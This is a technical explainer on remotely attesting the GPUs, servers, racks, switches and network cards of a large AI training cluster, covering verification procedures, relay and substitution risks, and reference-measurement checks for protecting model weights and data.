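# Attesting thousands of nodes, switches and NICs as one trusted training cluster

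## How remote attestation works and what a training cluster contains

Remote attestation lets a computing device prove to a distant party what it is and which firmware and software it booted. The device signs a report about itself with a key that its manufacturer built into the hardware. The distant party checks the signature and the report, and only then sends whatever the device needs, usually a decryption key.

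Remote attestation is fairly settled for a single device. It is harder to apply to training a large AI model, which runs on thousands of servers at once, often in a data center that the model's developer doesn't own. Each server holds training data, code and part of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model). Any server with the cluster's keys can decrypt whatever those keys protect, so a thief needs to compromise only one. The developer therefore has to attest the servers, their GPUs and the network devices between them, and keep them all in a known state for the weeks or months that a run lasts.

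### The roles

The usual vocabulary for remote attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334, defines a set of roles that fits any vendor's hardware. The RFC is informational and defines terms and data flows, but does not specify protocols.

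The device being examined, the *attester*, produces a report called *evidence*. Evidence consists mostly of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of firmware, software or configuration. A *verifier* appraises the evidence using information from two other parties. An *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device's signing key is inside genuine hardware. A *reference value provider*, often the same manufacturer, supplies the measurements that acceptable firmware should produce. The verifier then issues a signed verdict, the *attestation result*, and a *relying party* decides how to act on it. In one of the RFC's use cases, which is close to AI training, a service that holds a machine-learning model releases the model, or its decryption key, only to a device that has passed attestation.

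The verifier owner writes the policy for judging evidence, and the relying party owner writes the policy for acting on results. Both owners are typically administrators. Changing either policy can change which devices get the secret, but the change does not appear in any device's evidence.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe two ways of routing the messages. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back, and can show that result to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model saves work when one device needs secrets from several services, but the result can become outdated while the device holds it.

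### One GPU, step by step

NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU of the company's Hopper generation, was the first of its GPUs to support the whole procedure commercially. NVIDIA publishes only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting calls between NVIDIA's software and the chip. Put together with the RFC's account of nonces, the sequence runs like this:

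1. At the factory NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip, and issues a certificate for it. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use the key.
2. When the GPU boots, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it. It then mixes the fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for the new key with the old one.
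3. The verifier picks a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, which the GPU must sign together with its measurements. An attacker who recorded a healthy chip's report last month can't pass it off as today's.
4. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU, and the driver supplies the other three, up to NVIDIA's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier discards that one and uses its own copy. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
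5. The verifier checks the signature on the report itself. The report holds 64 measurement records, plus a block that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's startup firmware).
6. The verifier downloads the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for those versions, checks the signatures on these files as well, and compares record by record. One mismatch fails the GPU.
7. If everything matches, the verifier reports success, and the user can switch the GPU to a ready state.

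The report is a message in SPDM, an industry protocol that devices use to present certificates and signed measurements. NVIDIA's verifier documentation specifies version 1.1. The verifier can run locally, alongside the GPU it checks. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* also describes a cloud service that checks the report and returns a signed result. A customer who uses the cloud service depends on NVIDIA for the chip, the certificates, the reference values and the verification result. The RFC allows one entity to fill several roles, but this arrangement leaves the customer with no independent check on NVIDIA.

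A passing verdict has three limits. The nonce proves that the GPU signed its report recently, but, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the measured values may date from much earlier, such as the last boot. A pass also doesn't prove that the GPU belongs to the right owner. Their example is a company that allows only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Similarly, a genuine H100 in a thief's own server room has a valid certificate chain, so a verifier for a training cluster needs a list of the cluster's own devices as well as a list of good firmware. Finally, a matching hash identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is trustworthy. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind many hardware-security specifications, says that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it can be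 traced to something like an audit or a public copy of the code.

### From verdict to key

An attestation result protects nothing unless something enforces it. This is usually a key broker, a service that holds decryption keys and gives them only to machines with an acceptable result. Trustee is an open-source example from the Confidential Containers project, and Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* maps its parts onto the RATS roles. The key broker is the relying party, a separate attestation service is the verifier that evaluates evidence, and a third component stores reference values.

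In the background-check model, which is the common arrangement, an agent on the machine sends its evidence to the broker, which passes it to the attestation service. The service checks that the signature comes from real hardware, then compares the measurements with what the customer expects and returns a token. The broker applies its own policy to the token and either releases the key or refuses. The broker refuses by default; according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee denies requests from any client that hasn't presented valid evidence.

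A GPU, however, doesn't ask for keys. The program that asks runs on the server's CPU, and so does the local verifier when there is one. If an attacker controls that program, a healthy GPU is no comfort, since the attacker can simply copy the key once it arrives. The CPU side has to attest too, and the broker has to consider both answers. Intel offers a service that does this by verifying the CPU's report itself, forwarding the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returning both results in one token. (Proving that the two reports came from the same physical machine is a further problem.)

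### Confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

The hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines (VMs), can read all of an ordinary VM's memory. In a *confidential VM*, the CPU encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor and host operating system never have. The CPU also detects tampering and can sign a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

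This protection covers only the CPU and its memory. A GPU has to compute on unencrypted data in its own memory, so NVIDIA added a confidential mode that works only with a confidential VM. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing protected memory and most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register restrictions by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register window from outside. With the mode on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, while 1,042 fields (0.02%) still returned values. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so it is hard to assess how much those 1,042 fields matter.

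Data moving between CPU and GPU crosses PCIe, the server's internal link, where the host can observe it. The driver inside the confidential VM and the firmware on the GPU therefore agree on session keys, and each side encrypts data before placing it in shared memory for the other to read. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), this key exchange happens before attestation, and the GPU accepts programs only after attestation succeeds. However, Gu and colleagues found that most of the metadata around the driver's control messages stays in plaintext, which lets a hostile host follow the sequence of commands and perhaps reorder some of them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

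Multi-GPU servers add a second link, NVLink, which connects the GPUs directly to one another. In the eight-GPU Hopper mode that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, NVLink traffic is unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with protection on and off on a server with eight B200s. Training lost about 10 to 13% of its speed, all of it in encrypted traffic between GPUs, while well-configured inference lost 1 to 3%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the result, but their paired design is sound. The larger limitation is that they measured only one server and so left out traffic between servers, which a training cluster depends on.

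### A synchronous training run

Neither a modern model nor its training data fits on one GPU, so developers split both. In the arrangement that *SPARe* (2026) sets out, the GPUs form N groups, each of which holds one complete copy of the model spread over its members. A group may contain anything from hundreds to a few thousand GPUs. At every step each group works through its own batch of data and computes a gradient, a list of the small changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that batch. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same update. In the simplest form:

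new weights = old weights − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where gᵢ is the gradient from group i and η sets the size of the step. One worker's output thus ends up in every copy of the model, which matters a good deal if that worker is malicious.

The programs that do this work are *workers*, or ranks, typically one per GPU. They exchange data through *collective operations*, in which every member of a set of workers must take part. An all-reduce, for instance, adds up the numbers from all the workers and gives each worker the total. *Mycroft* (2025) describes the aim as moving gigabytes across GPUs within hundreds of milliseconds, which leaves little room for slow security checks in the path. The run is *synchronous*, meaning that no rank moves on until the exchange finishes. If one rank never enters a collective, the ranks that did enter wait, and *SCOUT* (2026) notes that a healthy rank may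 be the first to report the problem.

Failures are common at this scale. *MoFa* (2025) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) estimates one every 18 minutes for a cluster of that size. Developers cope by saving *checkpoints*, periodic copies of the weights and the optimizer's state, and restarting from the latest one. Because a checkpoint is a full copy of the model outside the GPUs, it needs encryption and its own key. Failures also force operators to keep repairing and replacing machines, although for security they would like the cluster's membership to stay fixed.

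### The adversaries

The designers of confidential computing were mainly concerned with a hostile cloud operator. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, eavesdrops on PCIe traffic, installs altered firmware on the GPU, and moves GPUs between VMs. The attacker may also use the management controller, a small second computer on the motherboard that gives technicians remote access to the whole server. Confidential mode aims to keep such an operator from reading or altering the workload. NVIDIA treats denial of service as out of scope, and an operator can halt a synchronous run by unplugging one server, at least until someone replaces it.

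An *insider* at the cloud company has at most the operator's powers and faces the same defenses. An insider at the model's developer may have better options. Someone who can edit the verifier's policy, add a reference value or approve a doctored build doesn't need to break any hardware, because attestation will then confirm that the doctored build is running. The Trusted Computing Group describes a state-level version of this, in which a government compels a cloud provider to deploy compromised software. Checking the software's hash doesn't help in that case if no outsider has seen the code.

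*Tampered hardware* may enter through the supply chain or during a repair. A counterfeit GPU has no key with a valid NVIDIA certificate, so it fails attestation early. Altered firmware should fail the signature check at boot or show up as a wrong measurement. An extra chip on the circuit board is harder to detect, because a component with no attestation key produces no evidence to reject.

The sources differ somewhat on attackers with physical access. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential mode addresses basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the memory or PCIe bus, but not sophisticated ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) takes a stricter view, that these protected environments defend against software attackers but are not secure by design against physical ones, so the security of the place where they run has to be judged separately. The stricter view seems safer for planning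 a training cluster, especially as anyone who physically extracts an attestation key can sign false reports with it.

### The example cluster

The examples below use a cluster of 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, or 16,384 GPUs, the same number that Meta used for Llama 3. We assume that each server produces 22 attestation reports.

| Device | Reports per server | Reports in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
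| Confidential VM | 1 | 2,048 |
| GPU | 8 | 16,384 |
| NVSwitch (chip that connects the GPUs inside a server) | 4 | 8,192 |
| NIC (network card) | 8 | 16,384 |
| DPU (network card with its own processors and operating system) | 1 | 2,048 |
| Total | 22 | 45,056 |

The 22 is an illustrative assumption, not a vendor's figure. Eight GPUs with four NVSwitches is the layout of NVIDIA's air-cooled Hopper servers, but one NIC per GPU and one DPU per server are guesses at a plausible design. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* documents attestation for its recent network cards and the BlueField-3 DPU, but the builder decides how many of them a server contains. The switches that connect the servers across the data center would add to the total.

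Even without them, checking 45,056 reports requires a very low error rate. Suppose one report in 10,000 fails for a harmless reason, such as a timeout or a missing reference file, and these failures are independent. A full pass over the cluster would then produce four or five false alarms on average, and would produce none only about 1% of the time.

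## Checking an eight-GPU server or a 72-GPU rack as one unit

The eight GPUs in a server constantly exchange pieces of the model over NVLink, so a secret given to one of them is soon within reach of the other seven and the switches between them. Refusing one GPU while trusting the rest would therefore achieve very little. The verifier should instead check all the parts of a server, or in newer systems a whole rack, together and give one verdict for this *trusted unit*. The example cluster still produces 45,056 reports, but the key broker has only 2,048 servers to accept or refuse.

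The difficulty is showing that the parts belong together. Twelve genuine devices can each sign a valid report without being in the same server, and the signatures look the same either way.

### NVIDIA's check of eight GPUs and four NVSwitches

Protected PCIe (PPCIE in NVIDIA's documents) is the multi-GPU confidential mode of the Hopper generation. It works only on air-cooled servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs and four NVSwitches, and it assigns all eight GPUs to one confidential VM. The mode protects the PCIe link between CPU and GPU but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. When NVIDIA announced the mode's general availability, it said it had removed NVLink encryption for performance reasons. With NVLink unencrypted, a tampered NVSwitch could read or alter whatever the GPUs send each other, so the switches have to attest as well.

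NVIDIA's *Architecture* divides the check into 16 steps, which a program called the PPCIE Verifier carries out. They come down to seven stages:

1. The user starts the program and chooses where verification will happen, locally or in NVIDIA's cloud service. The program then counts the GPUs and NVSwitches.
2. It runs a pre-check on each GPU and each switch to see whether the device is set up for confidential computing. No device has signed anything yet, so this stage catches misconfiguration and not much else.
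3. It collects a signed report from each GPU, or loads the reports from a file that the user supplies, and passes them to the chosen verifier.
4. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
5. NVIDIA's software tests the results against a policy written in Rego, a language for access rules, to confirm that the claims in them are legitimate.
6. The program performs a topology check, which should establish that the devices are securely connected in the expected configuration.
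7. It works out the overall result, sets the GPUs to their ready state and shows the user the status of each check.

In a sample run from NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the program finds eight GPUs and four switches. It generates a nonce, fetches evidence from all eight GPUs and attests them, then repeats the process for the four switches with a second nonce. The run ends with a table showing that the GPU pre-checks, switch pre-checks, GPU attestation, switch attestation and topology checks all succeeded.

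Users can't configure the built-in policy files, so a cluster owner who wants a stricter rule, such as a list of permitted devices, has to apply it somewhere else. The table also has no row for the CPU.

### What connects the twelve reports

A nonce shows that a report is new, but it doesn't show where the report came from, since the host can forward the 32 random bytes to any machine in the world. With two nonces, nothing that the devices sign links the GPU reports to the switch reports, so only the program that requested both sets connects them. Using one nonce for all twelve devices would link the reports but still wouldn't show where the devices are.

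The topology check is the stage that deals with location. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes its purpose but not its method. A sound method would need signed wiring information. For example, each GPU's signed report could name the switches at the other end of its links, and each switch's report could name the GPUs on its ports. The verifier could then compare the lists, and a switch borrowed from another server would appear in none of the GPU reports. If the wiring information came from the host's unsigned inventory instead, a hostile host could make it up.

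Another weakness in NVIDIA's sequence is that the PPCIE Verifier checks the topology itself, even when the user has chosen remote verification for the devices. NVIDIA's cloud service can sign results for the GPUs and the switches, but the statement that they belong together comes from a program on the machine being checked. An attacker who controls that program can make it print five rows of success without checking anything.

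This is why the CPU's report matters so much, although it isn't part of the PPCIE procedure. If the confidential VM's launch measurement covers the PPCIE Verifier, and not only the firmware and kernel, a remote party has grounds to believe the Verifier's result. Trust then runs from the CPU to the software to the GPUs and switches.

### Relay and substitution attacks

In a *relay attack*, a bad machine passes the verifier's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and returns that device's answer as its own. In a *substitution attack*, the attacker replaces one device with another before or after the check.

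A hostile operator could have a healthy server, B, and a doctored server, A. When the verifier challenges a GPU in A, A's host forwards the nonce to a GPU in B, which signs it together with its own measurements. The certificate chain leads to NVIDIA, the nonce is fresh and the firmware matches the reference values, but these checks apply to B's GPU and provide no evidence about A's.

Whether the operator gains anything depends on which chip shares session keys with the driver in the VM. If it is the chip that signed the evidence, the operator only forwards ciphertext, and B's GPU does the computation. If the driver has opened its session with A's doctored GPU while the evidence arrives from B, the training data goes to A. So the verifier needs a cryptographic link between the evidence and the session, as well as assurance that the driver is genuine.

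The operator can also relay every attestation request to B, which reports on its own CPU, GPUs and switches. These reports are consistent because they come from one server, so the topology check passes and A waits for the decryption key. In the usual defense, the confidential VM in B generates a key pair and includes the public key, or a hash of it, in the data that B's CPU signs. The broker encrypts the decryption key to that public key, so A can't read the message it receives.

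An attacker also gains little by swapping a GPU after the check. The hypervisor can't reach the session keys, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, and a GPU reset destroys them, so a replacement GPU couldn't continue the session. But NVLink traffic in that mode is in plaintext, so a replacement Hopper NVSwitch could read it without a key, and the server's owner wouldn't find out about the swap until somebody ran the check again.

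In a conference talk abstract, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on confidential computing and attestation at NVIDIA, list binding separate components into one trusted subsystem among the open challenges. They say this binding has to prevent relay and substitution attacks. They also mention inconsistent implementations across vendors and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

### Binding the GPUs to the CPU

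The most direct remedy is to put the GPU evidence inside the CPU's report. A TDX report, which Intel calls a quote, has a user-data field that software in the VM can fill with arbitrary data. The quote's signature covers both this field and the VM's measurements.

Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, use this method in Targon, a commercial platform that runs customers' jobs on servers with anonymous owners. They work for Manifold Labs, which operates the platform, and for Intel. They assume that each server's owner has full physical control of it and may be malicious, a harsher setting than most training clusters face.

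In each round, a checking node called a validator sends a nonce. Software in the VM then runs NVIDIA's attestation and obtains a signed report on the attached GPUs. It combines this with details of the server and places the result in the user-data field of a new quote. The validator forwards the package to a key broker, which sends the quote to Intel for verification. The broker itself then compares the VM's measurements with the expected ones and validates the GPU report. A server that fails any of these checks goes offline immediately. (The field holds only 64 bytes, enough for a hash of a GPU report but not for the report itself, so the full report presumably travels beside the quote.)

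The resulting quote proves that a VM with known measurements submitted these GPU reports. Whether it also proves that the GPUs are attached to that VM depends on how the VM's software obtained the reports. Targon builds the VM image itself and calculates the expected measurement in advance, so it can know how the program inside behaves. A different image whose program accepted GPU reports over the network could produce an equally valid quote for GPUs that aren't attached to the VM.

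Targon may also leave its switches unchecked, even though they see Hopper's NVLink traffic in plaintext. It runs its GPUs in Protected PCIe mode, but the package that Patidar and colleagues describe contains no separately named NVSwitch evidence.

Targon also binds each VM to an IP address. After a VM's first successful attestation, the broker records its address and refuses later requests from any other. As Patidar and colleagues claim, this makes it harder to copy an encrypted disk to another machine and start it there. A matching address is weak evidence against a relay, though, because an operator who owns both machines can usually route them through one address. If the address changes for any reason, the VM becomes permanently inaccessible.

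A *composite token*, such as the one Intel (2026) returns for combined CPU and GPU results, looks similar but proves less. The client collects the two sets of evidence separately, and one request can cover up to eight GPUs. The token's GPU section gives an overall pass or fail, then lists each device's identifier, firmware versions and nonce. The token has no section for NVSwitches. Intel's signature shows that one service accepted both sets of results, but the token could still contain a GPU report relayed from another machine. An owner can combine the methods by putting a hash of the GPU reports in the CPU quote before requesting the token.

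*Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a July 2026 NVIDIA post, describes another arrangement, in which NVIDIA's cloud service verifies a signed bundle that combines the GPU's report with the CPU's measurements. The post doesn't explain how the two are joined, and its description is hard to reconcile with the PPCIE sample run, which involves no CPU report.

A simpler safeguard is for the owner to record in the cluster's device list, at installation, which eight GPUs belong to each server, then reject any report from a GPU that isn't listed for that server. This blocks relays to GPUs outside the cluster and to GPUs in its other servers. The check depends on keeping the record accurate, and an insider who can edit the record can defeat it.

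On newer hardware, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) can help verify that a GPU is attached to a particular VM, so this check no longer depends on application software alone. TDISP sets rules for admitting a PCIe device, such as a GPU, into the protected environment of a confidential VM. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the PCIe link. Nertney and Mandakolathur present both as an option for Blackwell GPUs, given a compatible CPU, firmware and driver. Any PCIe switch on the path must also let the encrypted traffic through.

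### Can timing show that a GPU is local?

A different approach is to look for physical evidence that a particular chip answered. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, designed a test for rented GPUs that offer no vendor attestation. Their program measures how long each processing unit on the chip takes to reach different regions of memory, and the pattern of delays serves as a fingerprint. (The "topology" in the title is the layout inside the chip, not the NVLink wiring.)

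The fingerprint was stable on an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, with a median variation of 0.09 clock cycles. A classifier also assigned all 358 processing units from two chips to the correct chip. However, the chips were different models, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, while a training cluster contains thousands of GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for that case. Their verifier mainly recomputes hashes over a summary of the timings, so an operator who controls the machine could presumably hash recorded timings. They limit their claims to cooperative hosts and consider confidential-computing attestation stronger where it is available.

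They pair the fingerprint with a limit on distance. A network signal can't travel faster than light in fiber, so a round-trip time of ρ places the machine within a radius of

r = ½ · ρ · κc

where c is the speed of light and κ is about 2/3. One millisecond corresponds to roughly 100 km. Using 168 measurement points around the internet, they located a rented B200 to within 44 km of its claimed data center. A host can add delay but can't remove it, so a short round trip is good evidence that *something* nearby answered.

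That might expose a relay to another continent, but not one inside a data center. For two servers ten meters apart, the formula gives a difference of about 0.1 microseconds, far less than ordinary network jitter. Inside a building, the owner has to rely on cryptographic binding and an accurate inventory.

### Hopper and Blackwell compared

Blackwell's multi-GPU mode changes what the trusted unit has to contain.

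| | Hopper, Protected PCIe | Blackwell, multi-GPU mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one confidential VM | All eight | Up to eight |
| CPU–GPU traffic | Encrypted by software, through shared memory | The same, or TDISP/IDE with compatible hardware |
| NVLink traffic | Plaintext | Encrypted |

If NVLink is encrypted and only the GPUs hold the link keys, an NVSwitch can't read the data it forwards, so the topology check matters less for secrecy. The switch can still drop traffic and halt the run. The binding between CPU and GPUs matters as much as before, because the program that receives the decryption keys still runs on the CPU.

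The drawback is the training slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured. For inference, NVIDIA's July 2026 post reports throughput 1 to 7.5% lower on an HGX B300, an eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra system, depending on the number and length of requests. The headline figure of 98% of normal performance is near the favorable end of NVIDIA's results, none of which are for training.

At least for confidential containers, an owner can't split a Blackwell server between several VMs, although "up to eight" GPUs suggests otherwise. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same VM. The server remains the natural unit to check in both generations.

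### Why a rack is harder

NVIDIA's rack-scale systems don't fit the arrangement of one server, one VM and eight GPUs. The Grace Blackwell rack described in NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025) has 18 compute trays and nine NVLink switch trays. Each compute tray contains two Grace CPUs and four Blackwell GPUs, so the rack has 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. Administrators install the kernel, the GPU driver and the supporting services on each compute tray and reboot it. Each switch tray runs its own copy of NVOS, NVIDIA's switch operating system. The rack's 27 trays therefore run as separate computers, each with its own operating system.

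A program on one tray can nevertheless read and write GPU memory on another over NVLink. A service called IMEX (Internode Memory Exchange), which runs on every compute tray, sets up the mappings that allow this. In the guide's setup, the administrator lists the IP addresses of the participating trays in a text file, and the services contact each other over Ethernet. This is reasonable for a rack with a single trusted owner, and NVIDIA covers the more complex multi-tenant configuration in another document. But an IP address doesn't identify the software running behind it, so without another safeguard, a compromised tray stays in the group if it keeps its address.

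The switch trays pose a similar problem. Their software discovers which GPUs are connected where, assigns identifiers to the ports and programs the routes between them. If a topology check relied on this software's map of the rack, compromised software could pass the check by reporting a false map.

One verdict for the rack would therefore need acceptable evidence from the software on all 18 compute trays and from all 72 GPUs. It would also need either evidence from the nine switch trays, perhaps through their management controllers, or NVLink encryption that prevents the switches from reading the data. The verifier would have to confirm from signed data that these GPUs, and no others, share the fabric.

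The rack's verdict can also become outdated, because trays can restart separately. Tray 7 might come back with different software an hour after the rack has passed, while the other 17 keep running and sharing memory with it. The verdict would have to record which boot of each tray it covers, and expire when any tray restarts.

A false alarm also holds back more GPUs when the unit is larger. The example cluster's 16,384 GPUs would fill 228 racks. With one NIC per GPU and one DPU per compute node, as before, plus one report for each compute tray's operating system and one for each switch tray, a rack produces 189 reports. If one report in 10,000 fails for a harmless reason, about four racks fail on each pass, which holds back roughly 300 GPUs. With eight-GPU servers, the same error rate affects four or five servers, or about 36 GPUs. Retrying would clear many of these failures, but a synchronous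 run can't start until they are resolved.

### Grace Blackwell racks and the bare-metal mode

Grace Blackwell racks lack the confidential VM on the CPU that the eight-GPU approach depends on, so they have nothing to hold the GPU evidence the way Targon's quotes do. NVIDIA's comparison of its Grace and Vera processors lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and as supported for Vera, its successor.

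NVIDIA appears to address this with a mode called Confidential Bare Metal. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, dates its announcement for existing Grace Blackwell racks to October 21, 2026, and says more details are to come. The customer has to build and harden the host operating system and everything above it, because no confidential VM separates the workload from the host.

This matches one of three deployment types in NVIDIA's documentation overview, a host controlled entirely by the tenant and intended for AI labs with dedicated machines. During operation, the infrastructure owner is outside the trust boundary, while the tenant's host software and administrators are inside it. For a lab renting a cluster, this protects against a hostile cloud operator but does little about the lab's own insiders. Attesting the host also matters more, because a flaw in the host operating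 system now exposes the workload directly.

### What exists for Vera Rubin NVL72

The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, with confidential computing across CPUs and GPUs. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across the GPUs, the CPUs and the NVLink fabric. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises rack-scale performance close to that of unencrypted computing. If the product matches these descriptions, it has neither Hopper's plaintext NVLink nor the gap on Grace.

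These are launch claims, however, and encrypting every link doesn't show which devices it connects. For Hopper, an outsider can read the 16 steps, run the verifier and compare the output with NVIDIA's sample. Much less is public about the rack. Nertney and Gilson's abstract mentions a multi-node solution for confidential computing on Vera Rubin, and describes attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one trusted system as a challenge. It doesn't list the steps or identify the component that issues the final verdict.

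NVIDIA's documentation overview gives no rack procedure either, though an overview may be the wrong place for one. *Supported Platforms* lists Hopper and Blackwell GPUs but no NVL72 rack, and it covers only confidential containers. NVIDIA may still have a working procedure, which it may well share with large customers under a confidentiality agreement.

NVIDIA's product page describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as in full production, which means that customers can buy racks but doesn't establish that they can attest one as a unit. Super Protocol's October 2026 list of platforms for confidential computing still had the rack under "expected". For now, a developer planning a training run on these racks should treat a single attestation verdict for all 72 GPUs as a promise from NVIDIA, and ask the company whether the NVLink keys ever leave the GPUs and whether replacing one tray means attesting the other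 17 again.

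## Checking switches, DPUs and network cards

Data that one trusted unit sends to another passes through network cards, sometimes DPUs, and usually several switches. For each device, the owner has to decide whether to attest it or to assume it is malicious and encrypt the traffic through it. If the servers at both ends encrypt the traffic, a malicious switch between them learns little beyond which machines exchange data, when and how much, but it can still drop packets and stall the run.

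Encryption can't protect data from a device that needs the plaintext to do its work. Some switches, for example, can add up the gradients of an all-reduce inside the network, which reduces traffic but requires them to read the gradients. Encrypting each cable separately doesn't protect against switches either, because every switch on the path decrypts the packets and re-encrypts them.

Whether a network card or DPU can read unencrypted data depends on its configuration. If software in the confidential VM encrypts the data first, the card carries ciphertext, as a switch does. If the card does the encrypting to take work off the CPU, it holds the keys and can read all the data. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, an IETF guide to attesting routers and switches, expect a device that encrypts traffic to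 do so reliably and protect its keys, and they present attestation as part of how an administrator makes sure of this.

| What the device does | What it can see | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards traffic that the servers encrypted | Addresses, sizes and timing | Encryption; attestation is optional |
| Forwards plaintext, like the NVSwitches in a Hopper server | All the traffic that crosses it | Attestation |
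| Encrypts and decrypts on a server's behalf | That server's traffic and keys | Attestation |
| Adds up gradients | The gradients | Attestation, or a run without this feature |

### A request to the GB200 switch tray

NVIDIA documents the switch tray of its GB200 rack, a Grace Blackwell system with nine such trays, in unusual detail. Each tray contains two NVSwitch chips, a management controller (BMC), a programmable chip (FPGA) and a small computer that runs the switch operating system, NVOS. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes five external roots of trust (eRoTs) that answer SPDM requests, one for the BMC, one for the FPGA, one for the computer's startup firmware and one for each NVSwitch chip. Each eRoT is a separate security chip that hashes its component's firmware and signs the result.

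A verifier collects the evidence through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing hardware:

1. It logs in to the Redfish server on the BMC, over a dedicated management port, and asks which components can attest. The reply lists the five eRoTs.
2. It downloads each eRoT's certificate chain, which leads to an NVIDIA root.
3. It sends each eRoT a request containing a fresh nonce, the number of the certificate slot to use (0, where NVIDIA's chain is) and a code that asks for all measurements.
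4. The BMC opens a task, passes the request to the eRoT over the tray's internal management bus and waits for the answer. The verifier polls the task until it finishes.
5. The verifier downloads the signed measurements, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the values with NVIDIA's reference file.

The verifier never contacts an eRoT directly. It can also go through NVUE, the management interface of NVOS, where the nonce is optional and the BMC generates one if the request omits it. The verifier should always send its own nonce, because otherwise it can't tell a new report from a replayed one.

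The tray also has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what the computer loads as it boots. The TPM's signed report, called a *quote*, is available only through NVUE, on different network ports. A full check of one tray therefore takes six signatures, and a verifier that collects the eRoT reports through Redfish needs a second login to get the quote. The earlier estimate of 189 reports per rack included only one per switch tray. With six per tray, the rack produces 234. At one harmless failure per 10,000 reports, about five of the example cluster's 228 racks would fail each pass instead of four.

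### Comparing the answers with a CoRIM file

NVIDIA publishes the expected values in CoRIMs (Concise Reference Integrity Manifests), which are signed files in a compact binary format. Each CoRIM contains one or more CoMIDs, and each CoMID lists the expected values for one kind of component. According to NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, the tray has three firmware packages, each with its own CoRIM. The BMC package always includes the FPGA's firmware, so its CoRIM contains two CoMIDs. The two NVSwitches share one CoMID because they should run the same firmware except briefly during an update.

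NVIDIA tells the verifier's operator to cut off the first six bytes of a reference file, extract the CoMIDs with the open-source tool cocli, convert them to text, delete the first line and compare the values. These instructions don't include checking the file's signature. Anyone who automates them should add that step, because an attacker who can replace an unchecked reference file can make any firmware pass.

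NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists the 64 measurements that each eRoT returns. Only 28 have reference values. These cover the firmware that the eRoT and its component are running, both stored copies of each, the fuses that block old firmware and revoke signing keys, and whether anyone has installed a debug token, which opens a device for troubleshooting. Another 24 are reserved or unused. The other 12 include version numbers, build dates, the component's boot status and the eRoT's serial number.

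NVIDIA advises verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. That makes sense for a reference file that has to fit every tray NVIDIA ships, but a cluster's owner should still read each tray's serial number and compare it with the cluster's device list.

The TPM's evidence has a larger gap. A TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), and software can't write to these directly. It can only extend them:

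new PCR value = H(old PCR value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. The final value therefore depends on everything the computer measured into that register, and on the order. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025), reference values exist for only two of the tray's eight boot registers, PCR0 (the startup firmware) and PCR7 (the secure-boot policy, including the keys that approve boot software). PCR4, which covers the boot loaders and the kernel, has none.

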